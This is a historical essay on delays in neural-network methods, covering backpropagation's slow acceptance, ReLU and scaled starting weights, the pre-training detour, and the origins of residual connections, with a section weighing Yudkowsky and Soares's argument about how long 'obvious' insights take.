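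The delay is good evidence that backpropagation was hard to find, because capable people wanted the method and worked on the problem. Backpropagation required two changes together, replacing threshold neurons with smooth ones and sending slopes back through the network, and either change alone looked useless. A smooth neuron offered little advantage in a network with one adjustable layer, and Widrow and Lehr point out that a threshold is easier to compute. Sending slopes back through thresholds gives zeros.

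In other fields, engineers and numerical analysts worked with quantities that vary smoothly, such as speeds, temperatures and rounding errors, so they would think of calculating derivatives from the start. Five of the nine inventions came from such fields, including three of the four before 1980.

Researchers stayed attached to thresholds for a long time. After backpropagation had become popular, Winter and Widrow, in *Madaline Rule II*, were still developing a training method for threshold neurons, because backpropagation could not handle them. In 1988 David Andes, at a US Navy laboratory, replaced the thresholds in that method with sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions. Widrow's group then recognised that the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation. Everyone involved could have known about backpropagation by then, so this episode doesn't show that the same change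 would have led researchers to it in the 1960s, but it does suggest that the threshold was a large part of the obstacle.

### Werbos looks for a sponsor

Werbos had both halves of the idea by about 1971, as a graduate student at Harvard. Most of what follows comes from an interview he gave in 1993, and the other people involved might have told it differently.

Werbos first proposed the method as a project for a computing course. The teachers doubted that it would work and wanted him to prove some theorems first. One of them was Larry Ho, who had written a textbook on optimal control with Bryson. Optimal control had already produced the backward calculation, so if Werbos remembers correctly, an expert in that field heard the proposal and either did not recognise the calculation or did not trust it in this setting.

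Werbos then needed a senior scientist to back his thesis. Stephen Grossberg, who modeled the brain, told him that the work was either wrong or already done. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, objected to Werbos's use of neurons with continuous output. Werbos had brought textbook recordings that seemed to justify it, showing neurons firing in volleys of varying strength. Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator", and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who denied it. Werbos reduced the proposal to the method alone, and the committee now agreed that it would work but found it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

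The political scientist Karl Deutsch saved Werbos's thesis. According to Werbos, ten graduate students had failed to fit Deutsch's model of nationalism to real data. The standard statistical procedure ran too slowly, so Werbos programmed the backward calculation, and it worked. He received his doctorate in 1974, and the method became a command in a statistics package at MIT.

Few people working on pattern recognition noticed Werbos's thesis, *Beyond Regression*. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in the field, borrowed it in 1975 and let it get buried under other papers. He later wondered whether he would have paid attention if the title had mentioned neural networks, or would have ignored it anyway. Werbos mentioned the method in a 1978 article, but the appendix explaining it was cut to meet a page limit. He did not publish it for neural networks until 1982.

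Communication between fields was also poor. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish, published part of it in English in 1976, and didn't promote his method as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank says the work got little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. This obscurity explains why people had to reinvent the method repeatedly, but not why Ho, Grossberg and Minsky disregarded it after Werbos had described it to them in person.

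### The 1969 book

Popular histories usually blame *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without hidden layers cannot perform certain simple tasks. One of these is exclusive-or (XOR), the task of the nine-number network. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), the book led most people to give up on neural networks entirely. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* parodies a darker version of the story, about money, as a fairy tale in which Minsky and Papert use the book to kill off a rival for the favours of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency.

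The dates don't support blaming Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for the delay in finding backpropagation. Rosenblatt and Widrow had failed to find the method before the book appeared, and Werbos found it about two years afterward. Rumelhart read the book and took from it the problem he needed to solve. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the chapter he wrote with Hinton and Williams on the method, credits Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer could support any mapping from inputs to outputs, but that no learning rule as powerful as the one for single-layer networks existed for such a network.

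The book may still have reduced the number of people looking. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that researchers at the time interpreted the results differently, and that the verdict against neural networks became official because a rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols, was gaining institutions and legitimacy. In an interview published in 1991, Minsky called the funding story a myth and said the real problem had been a lack of good ideas. Work also continued elsewhere. Schmidhuber points to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Soviet Ukraine, who from 1965 trained networks one layer at a time, so they did not need a backward pass. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

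### Hinton's objections

Rumelhart began a systematic study of neural networks in 1979, and he knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors backward but had no principled way to do it. In 1982 he arrived at backpropagation by extending the Widrow–Hoff rule. He treated the neurons as linear, worked out how to train several layers of them, and then put in sigmoids. He recognised only afterwards that the result was gradient descent.

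When he described the method to Geoffrey Hinton, a colleague on the project, Hinton argued that it would fail. His first reason, which came from Rosenblatt's book, was that two hidden neurons with the same starting weights receive the same signals, change in the same way and remain identical. Small random starting weights solve this problem and were already standard practice. His second reason was that gradient descent only goes downhill, so it may stop in a local minimum, a valley that is not the deepest one.

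Hinton then tested the method. He expected that if he taught a network something and then disturbed its weights by teaching it something else, it would relearn the original material quickly. It did not, and he lost interest. A few years later, Sejnowski and Rosenberg found an effect similar to the one he had expected when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained with backpropagation.

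Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network whose neurons switch on and off at random and whose learning rule compares two noisy measurements. Terrence Sejnowski, who developed it with him, tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times faster. Rumelhart himself had so little confidence in backpropagation that he chose another subject for a talk that year, although he had prepared slides on both. After more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines, Hinton asked his research group for someone to program backpropagation. Nobody volunteered. They told him that real neurons send only bits, as Minsky had told Werbos more than ten years earlier. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

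Hinton tried backpropagation on the 8-3-8 encoder, a network with eight inputs, three hidden neurons and eight outputs. One input is on at a time, and the matching output should come on. Three all-or-none neurons have exactly eight combinations, so in a Boltzmann machine each input must get its own three-digit binary code. Hinton didn't find the structure he expected in the hidden neurons' weights and concluded that backpropagation wasn't much good after all. He then checked the error and found that it was zero, which meant the network had learned the task.

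The network had learned codes that use values between 0 and 1. In a solution that Rumelhart and colleagues published, four of the eight codes contain a value of 0.5, such as (0.5, 0, 0) for the first input. Hinton had nearly rejected a success because he was looking for the solution that all-or-none neurons would have needed. He already had the idea running on his computer and still found it hard to recognize.

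The worry about local minima was reasonable, but a small experiment could test it. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck in a local minimum twice. The only problem on which they could reliably produce local minima was adding two-digit binary numbers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made the method famous, reports that bad local minima had troubled only networks with barely enough connections for the task. It suggests that extra connections open paths around the barriers.

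### What the computers could do

In the 1991 interview, Minsky also said he had dismissed the method partly because it typically takes 100,000 repetitions, and computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive". The number is realistic. Rumelhart and colleagues needed 1,425 passes through 64 patterns, or about 91,000 presentations, to train a network to recognise whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical. But that network had only 17 adjustable numbers. At six operations for each number per presentation, training would take about nine million operations, not counting the activation function. A machine doing 10,000 operations a second, a speed that large computers had passed by the early 1960s, would finish in about 15 minutes, and would learn XOR in seconds.

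Slow machines did not stop anyone from finding the method or checking that it worked on small problems. If anything, they were a reason to want it, since the alternative of nudging every weight to see how the error changes takes far more computation. According to Werbos, Minsky had once built a learning machine that worked by nudging and estimated one slope per cycle, and its failure put him off the whole approach.

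Persuading people required a larger demonstration. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) presented NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. It receives seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units, 80 hidden neurons and 26 outputs, with 18,629 weights including thresholds. Finding the slopes by nudging each weight in turn would have taken 18,630 runs of the network for every update.

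Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk on 1,024 words of a child's conversation, and after 50 passes it chose the right sound 95 percent of the time. Without more training, it got 78 percent of the sounds right on 439 further words from the same child. A VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the time, processed about two letters a second with a network of 10,000 weights. At five letters a word, the 50 passes would have taken nearly three days for the full network, which was larger. That is in line with the "few days" they mention.

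In a separate experiment on the 1,000 most common English words, accuracy levelled off at 82 percent without hidden neurons and reached 98 percent with 120 of them. These are scores on the training words, so part of the gain may be memorisation. A commercial competitor, DECtalk, did the same job as NETtalk with hand-written rules and a table of exceptions. Even so, backpropagation clearly helped on a real task with the computers of its day.

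The same demonstration would have been hard to pay for in 1970. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. By that estimate, three days on such a machine in 1970 would have cost about as much as eight years in 1985. Access was also a problem. Linnainmaa's department in Helsinki had to use a computer in Copenhagen for heavy calculations.

### Four dates

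Backpropagation for neural networks became possible around 1960, since by then gradient descent could train a single neuron and Rosenblatt was already running networks on digital computers. By Werbos's account, it was first stated for neural networks in about 1971. Widrow and Lehr accept Werbos's 1974 thesis as its first publication, whereas Schmidhuber says the first published application to neural networks came in 1982. The calculation proved useful outside neural networks in 1974, when it was used to fit Deutsch's model. For networks, NETtalk in 1986–87 is a reasonable choice for the first success on a task people cared about. By mid-1987 backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with several layers, but most of AI took it up only after 2012.

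| Period | What happened | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1971 | Deliberate searches failed | Hard search, because of all-or-none neurons |
| 1971–1982 | Werbos had the method and few people listened | Neglect |
| 1982–1987 | Others found it again, doubted it, then adopted it | Neglect, ending as computing became cheap enough for convincing tests |
| 1987–2012 | Specialists used it, but most of AI did not | Missing resources |

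The first row is the least certain. If Amari's work counts, the search took seven years instead of eleven. If a control engineer's method counts as a statement of the idea, there was hardly any search, and the delay was in carrying a known method into a neighbouring field. We also know of only a few groups that tried and failed in the 1960s, too few to estimate the chance of success per year of work.

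MIT Technology Review attributes the last period, a wait of 26 years, to a lack of computing power. Computing power did matter. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group used graphics processors to set a record in recognising handwritten digits with plain backpropagation. But before then many researchers believed that backpropagation alone could not train networks with many layers. The error signal is multiplied by the slope of an activation function at every layer on its way back, and the slope of the sigmoid that Rumelhart and colleagues used is never more than one quarter. After ten such layers, these slopes alone reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its original size.

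## Why did ReLU and scaled starting weights spread only around 2010?

As an error signal travels back through ten layers of a network, it can shrink to a millionth of its size, leaving the early layers almost untrained. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient. Two simple changes greatly reduce the problem. One replaces the sigmoid with ReLU, and the other gives neurons with more inputs smaller random starting weights. Both had been published by 1988, but deep networks became routine only in the early 2010s, after researchers had spent several years on a much more complicated remedy.

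### How the signal vanishes

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any sum *x* into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is a quarter at *x* = 0 and smaller everywhere else. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of a quarter, but it would also turn an input of 1 into a sum of 4, where the slope is only 0.018. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, gradient descent may move the first layer's weights a million times more slowly than the last layer's. A step size large enough for the first layer would make the last one overshoot.

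Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed the problem in his 1991 German diploma thesis. The same repeated multiplication can also make the signal explode if the factors are larger than 1.

Researchers already used a partial fix, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 when a unit's weighted inputs sum to zero, but 0.42 when they sum to 1. Ten layers with a slope of 0.42 leave about one six-thousandth of the signal.

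ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive sum and 0 for every negative one. Along a path of active neurons, the slopes multiply to 1 whether the path crosses ten layers or a hundred. Inactive neurons pass nothing back, and in a network with random weights about half the neurons are inactive for any given input, but the other half still carry the signal. (Residual connections, which came later, give the signal a way around each layer.)

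The weights can also make a signal fade or explode. Suppose a neuron has *n* inputs, each of typical size 1, and independent random weights with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Each product of a weight and an input has variance *s*². The variances of independent terms add, so the neuron's sum has variance *ns*² and typical size *s*√*n*. The signal stays the same size from layer to layer only if *s*√*n* = 1, which gives *s* = 1/√*n*.

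With 100 inputs, the weights should therefore be about 0.1. Weights of about 1 would produce sums of about 10, where the sigmoid's slope is less than 0.00005. Weights of about 0.01 would shrink the signal tenfold at every layer. ReLU needs slightly larger weights, with a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), because it sets about half the sums to zero, which halves the average squared signal. Kaiming He and colleagues derived this correction in 2015. The same argument applies to the backward pass, with *n* as the number of neurons each neuron feeds into.

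### In print, but little used

The mathematician Alston Householder used the function behind ReLU in 1941 to describe nerve fibres that respond in proportion to a stimulus once it passes a threshold. Schmidhuber credits Kunihiko Fukushima with introducing it to artificial networks in 1969. Fukushima's network detected features such as lines in an image, using weights he set by hand. A competent reader could have built the network from his 1969 paper, so that year is a fair date for the first statement of ReLU. Fukushima also used rectified neurons in the Neocognitron of 1979, an ancestor of today's image-recognition networks, but he trained it with his own rule rather than backpropagation.

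After that, the function appeared mostly in studies of recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into them, according to *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011). In 2001, Yoshua Bengio, Charles Dugas and other colleagues had used log(1 + e^*x*), a smooth version of ReLU, in a network for pricing options, but Bengio did not publish on ReLU in deep networks until ten years later.

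Some recent papers mistakenly attribute ReLU to Agarap's *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (2018). Agarap revised the paper in 2026 to correct this, and credits Vinod Nair and Hinton with bringing the function into deep learning.

Scaled starting weights have a shorter history. Léon Bottou used weights proportional to 1/√*n* in a speech-recognition network in 1988, and others proposed similar rules in 1991 and 1992. Thimm and Fiesler, in *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, review these rules and find little theory behind them. Bottou gave no theoretical justification for his range of starting weights and did not compare it with others. *Efficient BackProp* (1998), a collection of practical advice by Yann LeCun, Bottou, Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller, contains the derivation above and recommends a standard deviation of 1/√*n*.

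### The detour through pre-training

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train deep networks that avoided the problem. They trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The first layer learns to capture the patterns in the images well enough to reconstruct them. Its outputs become the training data for the second layer, which learns in the same way, and so on up the network. After that, backpropagation adjusts all the layers together, using labelled examples. During this unsupervised pre-training, no learning signal has to cross more than one layer. Schmidhuber says he introduced the approach in 1991, for recurrent networks.

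Many researchers concluded that deep networks needed pre-training. Schmidhuber recalls the claim that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" using plain backpropagation instead. His colleague Dan Cireşan used it in 2010 to train the record-setting digit network described in the last section. Cireşan used tanh and the same range of starting weights in every layer, and relied on graphics processors to complete the slow training.

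Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated why ordinary training failed. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on four collections of images. One collection was an endless supply of generated pictures, each containing one of nine combinations of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. On these pictures, the five-layer network had an error rate of 82.6 percent with sigmoids and 27.2 percent with tanh, compared with 89 percent for random guessing. In the sigmoid network, the outputs of the last hidden layer had fallen to zero, where the sigmoid is flat, and never recovered.

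The tanh network started with weights spread evenly between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, which Glorot and Bengio call a "commonly used heuristic". These weights have a standard deviation of only 0.58/√*n*, so the signal shrinks by a factor of about 1.7 at each layer and about 16 over five layers. When Glorot and Bengio widened the range to correct this, the error fell to 15.6 percent. For layers of equal size, their rule gives a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, as *Efficient BackProp* had recommended twelve years earlier. Perhaps programmers had confused the standard deviation with the range as they passed the rule on.

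Glorot and Bengio also tried replacing tanh with the softsign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which flattens out more gradually. This simple change worked almost as well, bringing the error down to 16.3 percent with the old starting weights.

Experiments with ReLU began at about the same time. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009), Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu and colleagues compared ways of building an image-recognition network. They found that rectification (either max(0, *x*) or the absolute value) mattered more than any other ingredient when combined with a step that evens out local contrast. A two-stage network with random, untrained filters still recognised almost 63 percent of the objects in a standard collection.

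Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, derived ReLU differently. They imagined replacing a binary neuron, which switches on with a probability given by a sigmoid, with infinitely many copies of itself, each harder to switch on than the last. The expected number of active copies is very close to log(1 + e^*x*), which ReLU approximates with less computation. A network with one hidden layer and no pre-training misclassified 17.8 percent of cluttered pictures of toys with ReLU and 23.0 percent with binary neurons.

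Glorot and colleagues then tested whether ReLU made pre-training unnecessary. They trained networks on four image tasks, using two hidden layers for the toy images and three for the others. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified.

| Network | Digits | Small photographs | Distorted characters | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, pre-trained | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |
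| ReLU alone | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |
| tanh, pre-trained | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |
| tanh alone | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |

Pre-training did not improve ReLU networks on the two tasks with the most training images, the characters and the toys. It still helped when labels were scarce, and Nair and Hinton had found a benefit even with all the labels. Glorot and colleagues also tested whether ReLU's flat half would block the error signal. On the toys, they started with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually sharpened its bend, and the error rate fell steadily from 17.7 percent to 16.4 percent with ReLU itself.

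Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used ReLU in AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 with the help of graphics processors. In a passage quoted in Fleuret's *Deep learning 6.2. Rectifiers*, they report that a four-layer network reached 25 percent training error on small photographs six times faster with ReLU than with tanh. They add that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLU.

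Pre-training was also slow. In *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Tóth cites a speech network that needed 62 hours of pre-training and 17 hours of ordinary training. Tóth skipped the pre-training, used ReLU and got 20.8 percent of speech sounds wrong, against 20.7 percent for a comparable pre-trained network. Jarrett and colleagues had reached a similar view by 2011 in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, which they didn't publish until 2016. They wrote in the abstract that recent results showed little improvement from pre-training once networks had suitable activation functions.

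In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), Sutskever and colleagues gave each neuron only 15 non-zero incoming weights, so that its total input did not depend on the size of the previous layer. They also used momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. Together these changes let plain gradient descent train deep networks that had seemed to need more elaborate methods. Momentum failed with poor starting weights, and good starting weights gave much worse results when momentum was missing or badly tuned. Someone who tried only one of the two changes could easily have given up on it.

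### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list smaller starting weights, ReLU, and larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way. All three fixes sound obvious in hindsight, but they say each took decades to invent. They conclude that a field can't count on finding a simple solution as soon as it becomes important, or even "within the next two years".

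Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that if early mistakes would kill everyone, it is too dangerous to let researchers stumble toward the solution for decades. Researchers may answer that there is no other way to find it, but Yudkowsky and Soares see that as a reason to shut the work down.

Two of their three dates are too late. They say scaling the starting weights came six decades after McCulloch and Pitts proposed neural networks in 1943. But *Efficient BackProp* appeared after 55 years, and Bottou's version after 45. Counting from 1943 is also misleading, because the size of the starting weights matters little until someone trains several layers at once. Bottou scaled them only two years after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous.

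Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to their knowledge, the trick of taking larger steps first appeared in 2012, when Hinton proposed it. They seem to mean RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so that a steady gradient of 0.001 produces as large a step as a steady gradient of 1. Robert Jacobs had already published a rule in 1988 that gives each weight its own step size, raises it while the gradient keeps its sign and cuts it when the sign flips. In 1993, Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published Rprop, which multiplies the step size by 1.2 when the sign stays the same and by 0.5 when it flips, and ignores the size of the gradient. An error signal a million times too small would not slow Rprop down, as long as its sign was right. Even the momentum that Rumelhart and colleagues used in 1986 makes steps up to ten times larger when the gradient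 is steady, at a typical setting of 0.9.

Hinton made the idea work with small batches of data. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The weight should stay roughly where it is, but Rprop would move it nine times one way and once the other. RMSProp divides all ten gradients by similar numbers, so the resulting steps nearly cancel.

Their argument is stronger for ReLU. Backpropagation was widely known from 1986, and the first influential results with ReLU came 23 years later.

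With the dates corrected, much of the delay came between inventing a fix and using it widely. That delay can matter to a field as much as a delay in inventing the fix. AlexNet started with weights of the same typical size, 0.01, in every layer. The engineer Chintala (2014) retrained it with starting weights based on the 1998 paper. It reached the same error in 50 passes through the data, fewer than its inventors had reported, and Chintala saw the same pattern in two other well-known networks.

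The evidence also supports the claim about two years. Deep networks attracted wide interest from 2006, and simple ways of training them spread from 2010, four or five years later. One of those methods had already been published by 2006. But several methods worked, including ReLU, softsign, and tanh with properly scaled starting weights, so good solutions were not rare once people looked for them.

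### Could a workstation have shown the benefit in 1990?

For most of those decades, few people trained networks deep enough to need the fixes. Tóth writes that speech recognition researchers almost always used a single hidden layer and enlarged it when they wanted better results. With one hidden layer, the error signal passes through only one sigmoid, which shrinks it by at least a factor of four.

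The clearest evidence comes from Thimm and Fiesler, who published *Neural network initialization*, a conference version of their study, in 1995. They compared rules for setting starting weights in more than 30,000 training runs on eight real data sets, always with one hidden layer. These runs and a larger set on another type of network took several months of computing time on a workstation. They could neither confirm nor reject the idea that the best starting weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, and a single fixed size did nearly as well as the best setting they found. The benefit of scaling the weights was too small to detect in the networks people were using.

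This reply is partly circular, since people avoided deep networks because the ones they tried didn't learn. Still, people who needed scaled weights did find them. LeCun's group, unlike most, had trained image-recognition networks with several layers since the late 1980s, and two of its members, LeCun and Bottou, helped write *Efficient BackProp*.

The reply is weaker for ReLU, because ReLU improved even Nair and Hinton's network with one hidden layer. But that network had 4,000 hidden neurons, about 8.2 million weights and 233,280 training images. A 1990 workstation could do roughly a million operations a second on such programs, so one pass through the images would have taken about 133 days. Glorot and Bengio compared step sizes for their networks after 5 million updates of ten images each. That many updates to a network with five hidden layers would have taken the same workstation 48 years.

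Researchers could have compared ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid in a smaller test that took less than a week. A network with 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 56,600 weights, not counting constants. Training it with fifty passes through 7,000 small images of digits would have taken about 33 hours for each function. The sigmoid network would probably have learned slowly, since its four hidden layers cut the training signal to at most 1/256 of its size.

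However, accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished ReLU from tanh. In Glorot and colleagues' results without pre-training, ReLU made 14 fewer errors than tanh on 10,000 digits, equivalent to about three fewer on a test set of 2,000. Depth also added little on this task. In 2003, Patrice Simard and colleagues' network with one hidden layer misclassified 1.6 percent of the same digits, about as many as the three-layer tanh network.

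The benefit a researcher in 1990 could have noticed is speed, and testing for it didn't require a new machine. If the sixfold speedup that Krizhevsky and colleagues measured had carried over, a 33-hour run would have taken less than six hours, and people with slow computers had the most reason to care. But Krizhevsky and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varies from network to network, so the speedup might have been much smaller.

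| Idea | Possible | First stated | First shown to work on a task people cared about | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trained with backpropagation | 1971, when Werbos had backpropagation | 1969, without backpropagation | 2009–2010 | After 2012 |
| Scaled starting weights | 1971 | 1988 | 2010 for deep networks | After 2010 |

The difficulty of thinking of ReLU explains little of its delay, because Fukushima had published the function before most people could train a network with it. Until 1986, they lacked another idea, backpropagation. From then until 2006, networks were too small and machines too slow to show most of the gain in accuracy, and neglect is the most likely reason that nobody emphasized the gain in speed. Once deep networks were in demand, three groups reported good results with ReLU within three years. They came to it from image recognition, Boltzmann machines and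 models of the brain, though the later groups had read the earlier papers.

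## Why did residual connections wait until 2015?

In early 2015, the leading image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers. By the end of the year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had trained one with 152 layers, and their networks had won the ImageNet contest. They had put a residual connection around every two or three layers. If those layers compute *F*(*x*) from an input *x*, the whole block produces

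*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*).

The layers then only have to supply the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output. The connection has no weights to learn and requires only an addition.

This formula helps training because of its slope. If *x* and *y* are single numbers, a small increase in *x* raises *y* by 1 + *F*′(*x*) times as much, where *F*′(*x*) is the slope of the layers inside the block. Backpropagation multiplies the blocks' slopes together. Ten plain layers with a slope of 0.1 each would shrink the error signal to one ten-billionth of its size. Ten residual blocks with the same inner slopes would make it 2.6 times as large, and with inner slopes of −0.1, about 35 percent of it would remain.

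Two residual blocks with inner slopes *a* and *b* have a combined slope of (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*. A plain network would have only the *ab* term. The 1 is the part of the signal that bypasses both blocks, and it appears in the product however many blocks there are. Real layers handle long lists of numbers, so a matrix that leaves a list unchanged replaces the 1.

The inner slopes still have to be small, since a hundred blocks with slopes of 0.1 would magnify the signal almost 14,000 times. Batch normalisation, published earlier in 2015, helps prevent this by rescaling each neuron's values to a standard spread across a batch of examples. Each block then adds a contribution of roughly fixed size to a growing signal, so later blocks change it proportionally less.

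### Deeper and worse

Kaiming He and colleagues thought that scaled starting weights and batch normalisation had largely fixed the vanishing gradient. They were trying to solve a different problem, which they called degradation. Their plain networks got worse as they got deeper, even though they had checked that the error signals stayed at a healthy size.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" tested plain networks, which have no residual connections, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. A plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20 layers, even on the training photographs. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network would do well on the photographs it was trained on. With 110 layers, the plain network's error stayed above 60 percent.

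The result is odd because a 56-layer network could copy the 20-layer one and use its other 36 layers to pass the signal on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that plain layers have trouble learning to pass their input on unchanged. For example, a fully connected layer of 64 ReLU neurons leaves a list of 64 positive numbers unchanged if each neuron has a weight of 1 on its matching input and 0 on the other 63. A residual block does the same if all its weights are 0, which is much closer to where training starts.

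With residual connections, more layers reduced the error on the CIFAR-10 test photographs until the network became extremely deep.

| Layers | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 110 | 1,202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 8.75 | 7.51 | 7.17 | 6.97 | 6.43 | 7.93 |

The 1,202-layer network made errors on fewer than 0.1 percent of the training photographs, so its worse test result probably does come from overfitting.

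Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks with the same number of weights on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of validation images for which each network's top prediction was wrong.

| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The 152-layer network had an error of 21.43 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues did not establish what caused degradation. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but tripling the number of training steps did not remove the problem. They also found that layers in residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and that the outputs were smaller still in deeper residual networks, which supported their own explanation.

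These results also show that the idea was easy to miss. At 18 layers, residual connections made training faster but improved the final error by only 0.06 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that they saw no advantage when a connection skipped only one layer. A researcher who tried the connections in a shallow network, or around each layer separately, might reasonably have dropped them, because, as with Hanson's locks, getting close to the right design brought little reward.

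### Shortcuts in small networks

In 1961, Rosenblatt had already described three-layer perceptrons with connections that skip layers, as part of what he called cross-coupled systems. He had no reliable way to train the hidden layers, so the connections had no error signal to preserve.

Once backpropagation was available, skipping layers was an ordinary option. Plaut and Hinton's *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation* (1987) describes layered networks in which "connections can skip layers". The paper doesn't present this as a cure for any difficulty with depth, and the networks in its two main examples, which detect a rising tone and the edges in an image, each have a single hidden layer. The skipping connections also had weights that the network had to learn.

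In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock used "short-cut connections" more systematically. Their network had to tell apart the points on two interlocking spirals, and each of its layers fed every later layer. Every hidden layer therefore had a direct connection to the output, which gave the error signal a short way back. This works, but the number of weights grows quickly as networks get deeper. Connecting every pair of layers in a 50-layer network takes 1,225 sets of weights, compared with 49 for a plain network. A residual connection gives the signal a short way back without any extra weights.

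Cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere introduced in 1989, produced much deeper networks. It starts with no hidden neurons and adds them one at a time. Each new neuron forms its own layer because it receives the network's inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden neurons. On a denser version of the spirals, the method built networks of 13 to 18 hidden neurons and needed an average of 2,262 passes through the data, compared with 64,000 for Lang and Witbrock using backpropagation.

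Fahlman and Lebiere had little reason to look for a way to carry error signals through many layers, because their method trains each hidden neuron separately and then freezes its incoming weights. They regarded depth as a possible drawback and mentioned strategies for minimising it.

### A fixed path through time

Researchers working on recurrent networks did need to send error signals a long way. Because its outputs feed back into it, a recurrent network that reads a sequence of 1,000 items, one per step, works like a 1,000-layer network whose layers all share the same weights. This kind of depth takes little computation. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) give the example of a recurrent network with three neurons and five weights that can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s. Reading 1,000 digits with it takes only about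 10,000 operations, so computers of 1990 were easily fast enough for researchers to encounter the vanishing gradient this way.

Hochreiter's 1991 thesis on the vanishing gradient also proposed a remedy, connections with a fixed weight of 1, according to *Five Months in Munich*, an AI-assisted newsletter article from 2026 in which akmaier relays Schmidhuber's recollections. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built such a connection into the long short-term memory (LSTM), which they published in 1997.

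An LSTM stores information in memory cells. At each step, a cell's value changes according to

new value = old value + input gate × candidate.

The candidate is the value the network could add to the cell, and the input gate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the candidate it adds. A second gate determines how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. The network computes the candidate and both gates from the current input and its own previous output, using learned weights. Suppose a cell contains 3. If the input gate stays at 0 for 1,000 steps, the cell still contains 3. If the gate then rises to 0.5 when the candidate is 0.8, the network adds 0.4 and the cell contains 3.4.

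Along this path, the slope of the new value with respect to the old one is exactly 1, so the error signal can pass back through any number of steps without shrinking. A 1999 version added a forget gate, which multiplies the old value and lets the cell clear itself. If that gate stays at 0.9, less than 1/30,000 of the signal is left after 100 steps. Its developers therefore suggested starting the gates close to 1, so that the cell keeps its memory at first.

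The LSTM's update has the same form as *x* + *F*(*x*), but it connects moments in time instead of layers.

### From time steps to layers

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, brought the LSTM's gates to ordinary layered networks in May 2015. Each layer has a transform gate *T*, between 0 and 1, that mixes the layer's usual output *H*(*x*) with its input:

*y* = *T* × *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*) × *x*.

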